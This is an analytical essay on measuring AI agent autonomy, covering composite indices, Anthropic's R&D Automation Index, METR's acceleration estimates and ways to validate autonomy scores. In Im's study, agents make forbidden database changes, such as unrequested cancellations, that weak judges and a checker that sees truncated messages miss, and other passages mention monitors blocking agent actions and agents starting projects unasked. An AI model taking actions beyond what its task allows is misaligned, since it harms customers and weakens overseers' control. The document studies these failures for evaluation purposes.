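| Arithmetic mean | 0.700 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.675 |
| Geometric mean | 0.520 | 0.533 | 0.618 | 0 |
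| Minimum | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean, which Presgraves uses, assumes full compensation, since a gain of 0.1 is worth the same on any axis.

The geometric mean responds to proportional changes, so doubling a low score raises it much more than slightly improving a high one. Chojecki's index is non-compensatory, as he calls it, only when an axis scores zero. Otherwise, a strong axis still compensates for a weak one. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.3, the same as two scores of 0.3. His optional penalty for uneven profiles multiplies the index by the square root of the lowest score divided by the median. For an agent with a lowest score of 0.1, a median of 0.9 and an index of 0.52, that factor is √(0.1/0.9) ≈ 0.33, which lowers the index to 0.17.

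If the composite is the minimum, a high score on one axis can't offset a low score on another, but it also depends only on the lowest score. Our agent would tie with one that scored 0.1 on all four axes.

The best rule for combining scores depends on the purpose. A minimum score for memory makes sense if an agent must remember a patient's allergies to do its job safely, but a low score hardly matters if the agent sorts files and needs no memory. The OECD handbook says that weighting and aggregation should follow the theoretical framework. It also says that makers should either correct for compensation, where a high score on one dimension offsets a low score on another, or keep it as a real feature of what they measure. Neither Presgraves nor Chojecki gives a theory of how the parts of autonomy combine. Presgraves says that nobody has established that his dimensions deserve equal weight or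 that his levels are equally spaced.

The maker of a composite score could instead get weights from statistics, an expert panel or public opinion, all of which the OECD handbook covers. Statistical weights reflect how the indicators vary together, not how much they matter. Expert panels can judge importance, but they need to know what the score is for.

Rescaling can also change which agent ranks higher. The AAI scale sets a lower anchor for each axis, often the performance of a well-tuned single agent, and gives zero to anything at or below it. Suppose one agent scores 0.3 and 0.9 on two axes and another scores 0.5 on both. The first agent leads, with a geometric mean of 0.52 against 0.50. If the scale's maker raises the lower anchor of the first axis from 0 to 0.2, the agents' scores on that axis become 0.125 and 0.375, and the second agent leads by 0.43 to 0.34. Chojecki does ask evaluators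 to publish their anchors and report how sensitive the index is to them.

### How much work to delegate

Chojecki admits that his index can't tell a company how much work it can safely hand over. For that he proposes the "Delegability Frontier", a curve of the best average quality an agent can reach at each level of autonomy demand. A higher demand allows fewer human interventions:

allowed interventions = (1 − a) × maximum

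where a runs from 0 to 1. With a maximum of ten interventions per task, a demand of 0.6 allows four and a demand of 1 allows none.

Suppose quality falls linearly from 0.95 with ten interventions to 0.70 with none, and the company requires 0.80. The agent meets this standard up to a demand of 0.6, so a manager can plan for about four interventions per task. The curve also keeps independence and capability on separate axes, whereas the AAI-Index merges them.

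The proposal becomes less clear when it turns the curve back into single numbers. One is the fraction of autonomy demands at which the agent is good enough, here 60%. This fraction isn't a share of the company's work, and it depends on the chosen maximum. If the company sets the maximum at 20 and the agent still needs four interventions, the fraction becomes 80%.

The other number is the area between the curve and the required quality. Chojecki wrongly treats a larger area as equivalent to improvement at every autonomy demand. An update could make an agent much better with help and slightly worse alone, and the area would still grow. The areas of 0.29 to 0.42 that he reports for his imaginary systems use a different definition, under which the area is average quality and doesn't involve autonomy.

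Average quality also hides rare but severe failures. An agent that does 95% of its tasks perfectly and deletes a database in the other 5% could easily clear a threshold of 0.80. A company would need a separate limit on severe failures.

### Publishing the profile

Both scales' makers recommend looking at the individual scores as well as the composite. Presgraves considers the separate ratings the meaningful output and says his averages look more precise than they are. Chojecki calls composites useful but coarse and wants the scores on every axis published with them. In its study, Anthropic cites a 2025 proposal by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel for "agentic profiles", which describe a system by its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

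The OECD handbook describes a long dispute among statisticians over whether to combine indicators into a single score. Supporters say that such a score can capture something real and attracts the attention of the press and policymakers. Opponents would keep a good set of indicators separate, because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary. The handbook endorses neither view, but warns that a composite can disguise serious failings in some dimensions and says its makers should let users break it down into its parts.

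For agents, the opponents of composite scores have the better case. A country ranking can at least start a public debate, but a company usually needs an autonomy score for a particular decision, and most decisions depend on one or two properties. Someone worried about agents that start projects unasked can look at the idle ratings for goal formation, where Airi's 4 stands out. Airi's creativity rating is irrelevant to that concern.

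Profiles take more effort to read than a single score. Forty agents with 14 ratings each would give a company 560 numbers, and readers may well make up their own average. The company can avoid this by choosing the relevant ratings, and a minimum or maximum for each, before it sees the results. It still has to check the ratings, because publishing them separately doesn't make them independent. Airi's 14, for example, were all assigned by its developer alone.

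## Anthropic's index of automated AI research

Anthropic has Claude rate how much of the company's AI research Claude does, so it has the same problem as Presgraves on a much larger scale. The result is the R&D Automation Index, a prototype released in September 2026 in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, alongside figures on the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power. According to the index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

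### From work records to a percentage

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic defined the units of research work by drawing about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorting them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how each kind of task gets done and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude judge assigned an automation level.

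The levels come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. They start at AL0, with no AI involvement, followed by AI assistance and then the three levels that Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes.

- **AL3, "collaborates".** AI does large portions of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads".** AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
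- **AL5, fully autonomous.** AI identifies a problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without any human involvement.

More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and about two-thirds was at AL3. Anthropic found no measured area in which Claude had reached AL5.

"Leads" is too strong a word for the definition of AL4. Someone who leads a project usually decides what it is for, but at AL4 a person still chooses the task and writes the prompt. The level therefore describes how independently Claude carries out work and requires no initiative. It also depends partly on capability, since Claude has to be able to complete most of the task.

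"Supervises" could mean reading every result or glancing at a dashboard once a day, and Anthropic's oversight figures don't settle which is typical. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Automated monitors checked every action and blocked about one in 47,000. They also flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. But these monitors look for dangerous behaviour, and a researcher may be checking the same agent's results separately. The time staff spend on each AL4 task would be better evidence of how independently Claude works.

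The 26% also depends on how the categories are weighted. If all 378 of the most specific categories counted equally, Claude would lead about 98 of them. One category might be repairing failed tests, which happens hundreds of times a day, and another might be choosing the design of the next model, which happens a few times a year. Weighting by number of tasks would make the repairs dominate the index, while weighting by effect on the finished model could make the design choice dominate.

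Small changes in Claude's contribution near the boundary between AL3 and AL4 can greatly change the index. For example, if Claude's share of the work rises from 45% to 55% in 25 of 100 equally sized tasks, the judge might raise all 25 from AL3 to AL4. The share of work that Claude leads would then rise by 25 percentage points, although Claude's share of the total work would rise by only 2.5 points. Because so much of Anthropic's work is at AL3, a modest improvement in Claude could raise the index steeply.

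The sample may favour agents too. Agents leave a complete written record of their work, whereas two researchers who settle a question over lunch may leave none. The list of tasks also dates from July, so applying it to February would omit any work that people did in February but had stopped doing by July.

### Claude as worker and judge

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Anthropic's model-judged scores for tool calls carry the same risk. Comparing readings over time is also difficult because Anthropic keeps replacing Claude with newer models.

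If the judge changes between two readings, the reported rise reflects both a change in the work and a change in how it is rated. The following figures are invented.

| | February's work | August's work |
|---|---|---|
| Older judge | 1% | 14% |
| Newer judge | 6% | 26% |

A company that used the older judge in February and the newer one in August would report a rise of 25 percentage points. Using the older judge in both months would give a rise of 13 points, and using the newer one in both would give a rise of 20. A stricter new judge would instead hide part of a real increase. Changing the model that investigates the tasks can also affect the result, because a better investigator may find traces of AI work or human help that its predecessor missed in the same records.

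Anthropic's chart goes back to August 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If the same judge rated all those months, a change of judge can't have distorted the comparison between February and August, but it could distort the next reading. Whenever Anthropic changes the judge, it should re-rate a sample of the old records and publish both sets of ratings.

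A change of judge is unlikely to account for the whole rise. Anthropic also counted the hours its agents worked, and in March 2026 the total exceeded its staff's hours for the first time, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Counting hours doesn't require a judgment about who led the work, but the count is only weak convergent evidence because an agent can work for many hours under close direction.

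### Why 26% need not mean twice the speed

The most obvious outcome to compare with the index is the speed of research. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September 2026, found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. These findings are compatible with Claude leading a quarter of the work.

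Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains why. Speeding up one part of a process helps only as far as the other parts allow:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose the index's percentages were shares of working time and the tasks had to be done one after another. If Claude instantly finished the 26% it leads and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. If Claude instead only doubled the speed of the 64% at AL3, the gain would be larger, with research going 1/(0.36 + 0.32) ≈ 1.47 times as fast.

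As Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's October workforce study, reported by Business Today, found that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Little is lost while an agent waits, so an employee may sensibly run several at once and let most of them wait, but each decision still needs the employee's attention.

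Other figures from the same company show how far measures of AI's contribution can diverge.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Work led by Claude, August 2026 | 26% |
| Code merged per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2021–2024 level |
| Productivity reported by staff using the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times that without AI |
| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate |

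In a July note, METR (2026) estimated what the code figure implies for a researcher's total output. In a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard economic formula in which coding and other work can partly replace each other, a researcher who used to spend half their time coding would produce √8 ≈ 2.8 times as much. In every model METR tried, coding agents alone more than doubled output, provided that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. These estimates are for one researcher, and a company of such researchers may still have to wait for reviews or computing power.

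The benchmark and staff figures come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. It considered the staff polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because individual gains don't produce an equal gain for a company.

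METR's central estimate is closer to the system card's finding than it first appears. If research runs at twice its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level. That is just short of a doubling, though a doubling is well within the uncertainty. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, nevertheless thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

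Infobae reports two METR warnings about the speed estimate. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80% figure.

If METR is right, research can also speed up while the index stays low. Anthropic's staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant, yet research had sped up considerably. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A regulator who waited for a high AL4 or AL5 share before acting could therefore miss much of the acceleration.

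### Two readings of the trend

Anthropic presents the index as a way to see how close the industry is to recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor by itself. The AL5 share is the published figure closest to that definition, and it was zero. A rise in the AL4 share shows that people are handing over more of the execution, which may or may not lead to them handing over the rest of the work. In a statement after METR's assessment, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

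Ramez Naam was more sceptical. In September 2026 he saw no sign of an "intelligence explosion", and he read agents' results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's later figures are hard to reconcile with that reading, since the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. His broader objection, that benchmark gains may overstate gains on real work, is stronger. If so, METR's 1.9 may be too high, and an automation index could rise steeply while useful research increases much less.

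### All of the engineering and none of the answers

The quality of the work is a separate question from who did it. Kirgis and colleagues tested the quality of agents' research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the central research questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each paper. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work. Kirgis and colleagues call this design a "shadow evaluation".

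The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. Open-ended questions have no automatic test, so someone has to judge the answers. Kirgis and colleagues, who consider ordinary peer review overstretched and inconsistent, chose the original authors as judges. These authors know the problem well but may favour their own approach. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at such work.

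The study shows how a score can mislead when it counts work as led by an agent without judging its quality. A research project might consist of 20 tasks, of which 17 are engineering and three require deciding which experiment to run or what a result means. A count of tasks gives those three only 15% of the weight, even though they decide whether the project succeeds. An agent that did the 17 well and the three badly would be credited with leading 85% of the tasks, or all of them if nobody stepped in, on a project that failed.

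The objection is weaker inside a company than in this example, because Anthropic's researchers probably wouldn't keep handing over tasks that came back useless, and reviewers reject some bad code before it enters the product. But these checks work best for code, where mistakes tend to show up quickly. A poorly chosen experiment can finish and produce clear results that nobody needed. Anthropic could address this by having reviewers grade a sample of the AL4 work and reporting the share that was both led by Claude and accepted by reviewers.

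### What would make the 26% more credible

The index most needs blind human ratings. Researchers who do the work, along with some outsiders, could rate a few hundred task records without knowing Claude's ratings or the month each record came from. The month should be hidden because raters who expect automation to increase may rate later work higher. If people can't agree on where AL3 ends and AL4 begins, a figure as precise as 26% is misleading, however accurate Claude is as a judge.

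A second laboratory should also apply the same rubric. Campbell reports that Anthropic believes other laboratories could reproduce the index, with third-party validation. If each company used its own model as the judge, a difference between 26% and 40% might come more from differences between the judges than between the laboratories, so each judge would need to rate a sample of the other company's records. Confidentiality makes this difficult, though the outside evaluators Anthropic plans to embed could do it without either company seeing the other's work.

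Finally, the index has not been tested against a prediction made in advance. Before the next reading, Anthropic could predict that staff will spend fewer hours per accepted result in the categories that Claude newly leads than in similar categories still at AL3. If hours fell only in the newly led categories, the move from AL3 to AL4 would correspond to a real change in how much work people have to do. If they fell equally in both, the distinction between "collaborates" and "leads" would add little to a count of how many tasks involve AI.

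## How an autonomy score can be tested

Most of the autonomy scores described so far come with a definition and a formula but no test against anything outside the score. A company that keeps logs of its agents could run such a test in seven steps.

1. State what decision the score will inform.
2. Choose the property it should measure.
3. Collect agents and deployments that differ widely on that property.
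4. Have raters score them without knowing whose agent they are rating.
5. Compare the score with other measures of the same property and of neighbouring ones.
6. Change one feature of an agent at a time and see whether the score responds.
7. Predict later outcomes in writing before collecting them.

### The use, the construct and the sample

Writing down a score's intended use before testing it stops a company from later choosing whichever interpretation the results support. The use also determines which scores the company needs. To decide which ten of its forty agents a security reviewer should examine first, a company needs a score for authority, because the reviewer cares about damage, and probably a separate one for independence. To decide how many engineers to keep on call, it needs only the independence score.

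Defining the construct also means deciding borderline cases. An approval rule is partly a permission, since the agent may not act without a signature, and partly human involvement, since an engineer has to read the request. If the company counts the rule toward both scores, that overlap alone will make them correlate. In the examples below, approvals count toward independence, and authority covers only tools, data and credentials.

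The sample needs some agents with wide access and close supervision, like the production agent, and others with narrow access and little supervision, like the overnight agent. If every agent with wide access also runs alone, an authority score and an independence score will rank the agents in the same order, and the company can't tell which property each score measures. The sample should also include the same agent in several deployments, with novice and expert users, and with approval switched on and off.

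Small samples give unstable results. *AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) scored 50 AI agents partly on how widely developers had adopted them and how favourably people wrote about them online. In an earlier version with 36 agents, the two measures had a weak positive correlation. Adding 14 agents changed the correlation to −0.29. The researchers suggest that popular tools attract more criticism, but acknowledge that they thought of this explanation only after seeing the result.

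### Blind ratings

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) is a good example of blind rating. It uses tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or a shop and can change a database, for instance by cancelling a booking. Two annotators independently labelled 120 conversations. They saw the policy, the conversation and the changes to the database, but not the model's name, the experimental condition, the benchmark's answer or any automatic verdict. The annotators were Im and a colleague, and outside annotators would have been more convincing.

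The two annotators answered three questions about each conversation. Kappa was 0.69 for whether the agent had handled the request correctly, 0.48 for whether it had been right to change the data or leave it alone, and 0.31 for whether it had complied with the policy. The compliance figure comes from a second rating of the conversations, after the annotators had met to agree on a criterion. Raw agreement on compliance rose from 65% to 74%, but both annotators also marked more conversations as compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

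Raters of autonomy should expect similar trouble, because judging how independently an agent worked takes at least as much interpretation as judging whether it followed the policy. Raters tend to agree more when they are asked for facts. Caban had three language models repeat his coding of 55 papers, and the four raters agreed well on which agreement statistic a paper reported (alpha 0.83) but much less on whether the paper had used it soundly (0.54). Raters of agents could likewise count approvals, corrections and questions, and a published formula could be used to convert the counts into a score.

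The models also had to quote the sentence behind each answer, and 8 to 10% of the quotations appeared nowhere in the papers. A company that uses a model judge should therefore require the judge to quote the log for every approval or correction it reports, and use software to check that the quotation is there. Adding judges may not help. Caban cites an experiment in which one language model agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.57, while a panel of three agreed at 0.43.

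### A matrix of constructs and methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which shows whether measures correlate because they reflect the same construct or because they share a method. Researchers measure several constructs, each by several methods, and put all the correlations in one table.

The invented matrix below covers authority (A), independence (I) and capability (C). A rater can measure each from an agent's configuration, from its logs or by having a model judge score it. For authority, the configuration lists the agent's permissions, and the logs show the range of tools and data it used. For independence, the configuration gives the approval settings, and the logs show the share of steps taken without human involvement. For capability, the rater can look up the published benchmark score of the model named in the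 configuration, or use the logs to count the tasks the agent finished correctly.

| | A config | I config | C config | A logs | I logs | C logs | A judge | I judge | C judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A config | (0.95) | | | | | | | | |
| I config | 0.12 | (0.90) | | | | | | | |
| C config | 0.19 | 0.29 | (0.90) | | | | | | |
| A logs | **0.64** | 0.11 | 0.17 | (0.85) | | | | | |
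| I logs | 0.13 | **0.55** | 0.32 | 0.12 | (0.70) | | | | |
| C logs | 0.20 | 0.31 | **0.60** | 0.18 | 0.34 | (0.80) | | | |
| A judge | **0.55** | 0.09 | 0.15 | **0.49** | 0.10 | 0.16 | (0.80) | | |
| I judge | 0.09 | **0.35** | 0.21 | 0.08 | **0.39** | 0.22 | 0.43 | (0.70) | |
| C judge | 0.17 | 0.25 | **0.49** | 0.15 | 0.28 | **0.52** | 0.46 | 0.60 | (0.80) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities. The bold numbers are correlations between different measures of the same construct, and Campbell and Fiske wanted these to be clearly above zero. They also wanted each bold number to be higher than the correlations between either of its two measures and measures of other constructs. This matters most when those other measures use the same method, because a shared method can raise a correlation by itself.

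Configuration and logs pass the test because their two measures of independence correlate at 0.55, well above the correlations between independence and capability within each method (0.29 and 0.34).

The model judge does worse. Its independence ratings correlate at 0.39 with independence in the logs and 0.35 with independence in the configuration, but at 0.60 with its own capability ratings, perhaps because a single overall impression shapes both ratings. Its authority ratings narrowly pass, since they correlate more strongly with authority in the configuration (0.55) and logs (0.49) than with its other two ratings (0.43 and 0.46). A company with these results could keep the judge for authority and calculate independence from logs.

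Campbell and Fiske also checked whether the correlations between constructs followed the same pattern under every method. Here independence and capability have the highest correlation under each method, which suggests that the two really are related.

### Correcting for unreliability

Random errors in two measures lower the correlation between them, so two scores can look more distinct than they are. The usual correction is

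corrected r = r / √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

The judge's independence and capability ratings correlate at 0.60 and have reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.80:

0.60 / √(0.70 × 0.80) = 0.60 / 0.748 ≈ 0.80

After correction, the two ratings share about 64% of their variance (0.80²), so the judge barely distinguishes two constructs that are supposed to be different. The log measures have the same two reliabilities, but correction raises their correlation only from 0.34 to 0.45. The constructs are therefore more distinct than they appear from the judge's ratings.

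The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a judge misreads a record and bases both ratings on the misreading, the errors will be related and the corrected value will be too high. Rating each construct in a separate run reduces this problem.

The reliabilities also have to account for errors a judge makes every time, which running the same judge twice on the same records doesn't reveal. If a company did this, found a reliability of 0.98 for both ratings and used that figure, the corrected correlation would be only 0.61, and the ratings would look fairly distinct.

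Sample size limits the conclusion too. With forty agents, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.35 to 0.77. Dividing both ends by 0.748 gives a corrected range from 0.47 to just over 1, so a sample of forty is too small to show whether the judge distinguishes the constructs. With 200 agents, the corrected range would be about 0.67 to 0.91.

### A judge that agrees with itself

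Im measured how far a judge can be consistent but wrong. The experiment tested two agent models on 90 tasks under four sets of safeguards, running each combination three times, for a total of 2,160 conversations. The benchmark's own "native" scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with a correct answer. The language model GPT-4.1 mini also judged each conversation twice without seeing that answer.

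The judge gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of conversations, but agreed with native scoring in only 56.2%. That is only slightly above the roughly 53% agreement expected by chance, given that the judge passed about 96% of conversations and native scoring passed 53%. Im's counts imply a kappa of roughly 0.8 between the judge's two verdicts and about 0.07 between the judge and native scoring.

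Native scoring isn't perfect, so Im also compared every evaluator with the two annotators' labels. The "boundary evaluator" uses no language model. It checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether a change occurred. In the table, a wrong decision means the agent changed data when it shouldn't have, failed to make a necessary change or made the wrong one. A forbidden change is one the agent made when the task called for none.

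| Evaluator | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Forbidden changes caught (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 40 | 11 | 9 |
| Boundary evaluator | 24 | 11 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 51 | 11 | 40 |

The boundary evaluator's 11 out of 11 overstates how well it works, because Im counted a conversation among the 11 only if the agent had made a change the task didn't call for, which is what the evaluator detects. The 24 out of 53 is a fairer result. In most of the wrong decisions the evaluator missed, the agent made a change that the task did call for, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

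A polite conversation that ends with a cancelled booking looks like good service, and GPT-4.1 mini, acting as a judge, passed ten of the 11 forbidden changes even with the full transcript. Giving the policy to Sol, a much stronger judge, made it catch all 11, but it then failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right. The wording and contents of a judge's prompt can greatly change how strict the judge is, so a company should validate the exact prompt it intends to use.

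The models in this study come from one vendor and the tasks from two kinds of customer service, so the percentages may not apply to other agents. The 2,160 conversations consist of 24 attempts at each of 90 tasks. Im accounted for this repetition by resampling whole tasks when calculating the uncertainty, and an autonomy study with many runs per agent should likewise resample whole agents.

### Whether errors multiply

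A score usually passes through several stages before anyone reads it, and each stage can add errors. Caban argues that the losses multiply. His model covers evaluations in which software generates the tasks, simulates the users and judges the results:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

Each V is the validity of one stage, on a scale from 0 to 1. If three stages keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, at most 42% remains.

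The general warning is sound, since careful judging can't make up for a badly chosen task. The inequality is less well supported. Caban presents it as a conceptual bound rather than a proved theorem, although his appendix calls it mathematically correct. He defines V₁ by how closely the generated tasks match an ideal set, V₂ by agreement between simulated and real outcomes, and V₃ by agreement among raters. But he never defines V_total separately, so it's unclear what their product limits.

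If V_total means the correlation between a score and the true property, classical test theory provides a counterexample to Caban's bound. Suppose the tasks and simulation are perfect and the ratings have a reliability of 0.64. The bound is then 0.64, but the ratings can correlate with the true values at √0.64 = 0.80. If V_total means the share of variance that the score and the property have in common, the example is consistent with the bound, because 0.80² = 0.64.

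Errors can also cancel. If overly difficult simulated customers lower an agent's success rate by 10 points and a lenient judge raises it by the same amount, the average will be right even though many individual verdicts are wrong.

Caban couldn't complete the calculation for any of the five benchmark configurations he examined. Most use a fixed rule to judge results, so he had no rater agreement to measure. For one benchmark, he also combined a V₁ from airline tasks with a V₂ from retail tasks. His argument is therefore a good reason to check every stage, but it can't be used as a formula for discounting a score.

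A company can test the whole chain at once instead of multiplying figures for each stage. Observers could sit with a few dozen users for a week and note every time someone checks, corrects or discusses an agent's work, including in other software. Comparing their notes with the final independence score would show the total error, regardless of how the errors at each stage combined.

### Changing permissions and supervision separately

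Correlations can't show that a score responds to authority rather than to something that usually accompanies it. In the experiments on degree of automation, researchers avoided this problem by setting the degree themselves, and a company can do the same with its agents. It could copy the production agent's system into a sealed environment, fill the copy with realistic fake data and run the same tasks under four conditions. The table gives invented results for an authority score and an independence score that both work as intended.

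| | Engineer approves every step | Engineer checks only the end result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can only read data | Authority 30, independence 20 | Authority 30, independence 75 |
| Agent can read, change and delete data | Authority 70, independence 20 | Authority 70, independence 75 |

Widening an agent's permissions while human involvement stays the same should raise only the authority score. Removing approvals while permissions stay the same should raise only the independence score. An average of the two scores would rise in both cases. If wider permissions raised the independence score from 20 to 40 although the engineer still approved every step, the independence score would partly measure authority.

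Human involvement is hard to hold constant. An engineer who knows that an agent can delete the customer database will read its requests more carefully, and an agent with more tools may have fewer questions. The company can script the engineer's part, with fixed approval points and prepared answers to likely questions, and then repeat the experiment with engineers who behave as they like. In the repeat, an independence score that fell after the permissions widened could be correct, because the engineers might be supervising more closely.

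If an agent is given a new permission but never uses it, a score based on its configuration should still rise. A score based on its logs might not change, which would show that the score measures the authority the agent uses rather than all the authority it has.

Each condition must also match its label. Im tested whether safeguards reduce forbidden changes. Without safeguards, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of conversations, and adding a second model to check each change did not significantly reduce that rate. But the checker received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one conversation, the status of a customer's order began at character 950, so the checker could not confirm it and repeatedly rejected a legitimate change. The condition was meant to test careful oversight, but the checker lacked the information it needed. The sealed experiment would have a similar flaw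 if an engineer approved every step without reading it.

### Choosing outcomes

An autonomy score should predict how often people intervene, or how many minutes they spend on it. The interventions must come from a later period than the logs used to compute the score, or the same events will count toward both the score and the outcome it is meant to predict. Few interventions may only mean that nobody was paying attention. A company can check this in a test environment by planting errors in some of the agent's work and counting how many the users catch.

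Unrequested actions are a suitable check on an initiative score, provided no schedule or outside event triggered them. A developer can list in advance which actions each type of request calls for, and software can flag any others. The boundary evaluator works the same way, and both methods miss cases where an agent performs the right kind of action on the wrong customer's account.

Security reviewers care most about incidents. An authority score should predict how much harm incidents cause better than it predicts how many occur, because an agent with few permissions can make many mistakes but each should do little harm. Serious incidents are rare, which makes this prediction hard to test. If they occurred once per 1,000 days of agent operation, forty agents would take 500 days to produce about 20. Actions blocked by a safeguard are more common and can be used as a substitute measure, but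 their number also depends on how strict the safeguard is.

All three outcomes depend on the agent's tasks. Without safeguards, agents in Im's study made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones, perhaps because airline policy gives more reasons to refuse a request. At those rates, if two companies used the same agent, one with 80% airline and 20% retail work would see forbidden changes in 15.6% of conversations, and one with the reverse mix would see them in 4.5%. The agent would look more than three times as prone to unrequested actions at the first company. Comparing agents on the same type of task removes most of this distortion.

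User skill can hide the effect of an agent's authority on how much damage it causes. A sensible company gives its high-authority agents to its best engineers, who prevent many accidents. Those agents might then cause no more damage than low-authority ones, and the authority score would seem useless, even though wider access raises the risk for any given user. Randomly assigning users to agents would solve this. If the company can't do that, it can compare the damage when the same engineer uses agents with different authority scores on similar tasks.

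The timing of the measurement also matters, because companies often withdraw an agent's credentials after an accident. If a company measures authority after doing so, the agents that caused the damage will appear to have the least authority.

### Predictions made in advance

Economists measuring central bank independence faced a similar choice between rules and practice. In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared a legal index, based on central bank laws in 72 countries, with how often the banks' governors changed. Greater legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where frequent changes of governor went with higher inflation. The law was apparently a poor guide to practice in developing countries, and an agent's configuration may be an equally poor guide wherever users ignore or work around it. Turnover is also an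 imperfect measure, since a governor who always obeys the government may keep the job for decades, and high inflation may get a governor dismissed.

Gao and colleagues' composite score for AI agents measures general standing, not autonomy, but they tried to keep the outcomes separate from the score when they tested it. The composite weights benchmark results at 35%, adoption at 25%, public sentiment at 20% and the health of the surrounding software project at 20%. Adoption includes stars on GitHub, a site where developers share code, so correlating the full composite with stars would partly compare stars with themselves.

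One test left adoption and project health out of the score and used the remaining two parts to score the 35 agents with public GitHub repositories. This reduced score correlated at 0.52 with GitHub stars, 0.49 with the number of questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow and 0.44 with installations of the agent's extension for a popular code editor. The last result is weak because only 11 of the 35 agents had any installations. With only 35 agents, even the 0.52 correlation has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.73.

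Removing the overlap was the right approach, but the results support only the remaining parts, which make up 55% of the composite's weight. The separation is also slightly incomplete, since about 4% of the collected texts came from Stack Overflow. Across all 50 agents, adoption was almost uncorrelated with benchmark results (0.05) and negatively correlated with sentiment, yet among the 35 included agents, benchmark results and sentiment together predicted stars fairly well. The excluded agents may explain the difference, because closed products that publish no usage figures get an adoption score of zero.

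Those zeros also distort the full composite. Among the 11 agents with published results on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, the composite's correlation with those results was only 0.03. Gao and colleagues warn about this and don't claim that closed products are worse. An autonomy score could easily err in the opposite direction by treating a product that keeps no record of approvals as one that never needs approval.

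The researchers also say that their approach would be refuted if, for example, a study found that developers' choice of tools correlated above 0.9 with benchmark scores alone. This standard is lenient, since a correlation of 0.8 would already leave little for the other signals to explain.

The company with forty agents could set itself a harder test. Before March, it could write down a prediction that the third of its agents with the highest authority scores will cause at least twice as much damage per 1,000 tasks as the lowest third by September. It should also predict that the score will do better than a trivial measure, such as the number of tools each agent has, because simple rules can be hard to beat. On policy compliance, all four evaluators that Im applied to the full set of conversations matched the human labels less often (60 to 67%) than a rule that called every conversation compliant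 (69%).

### Grading the finished study

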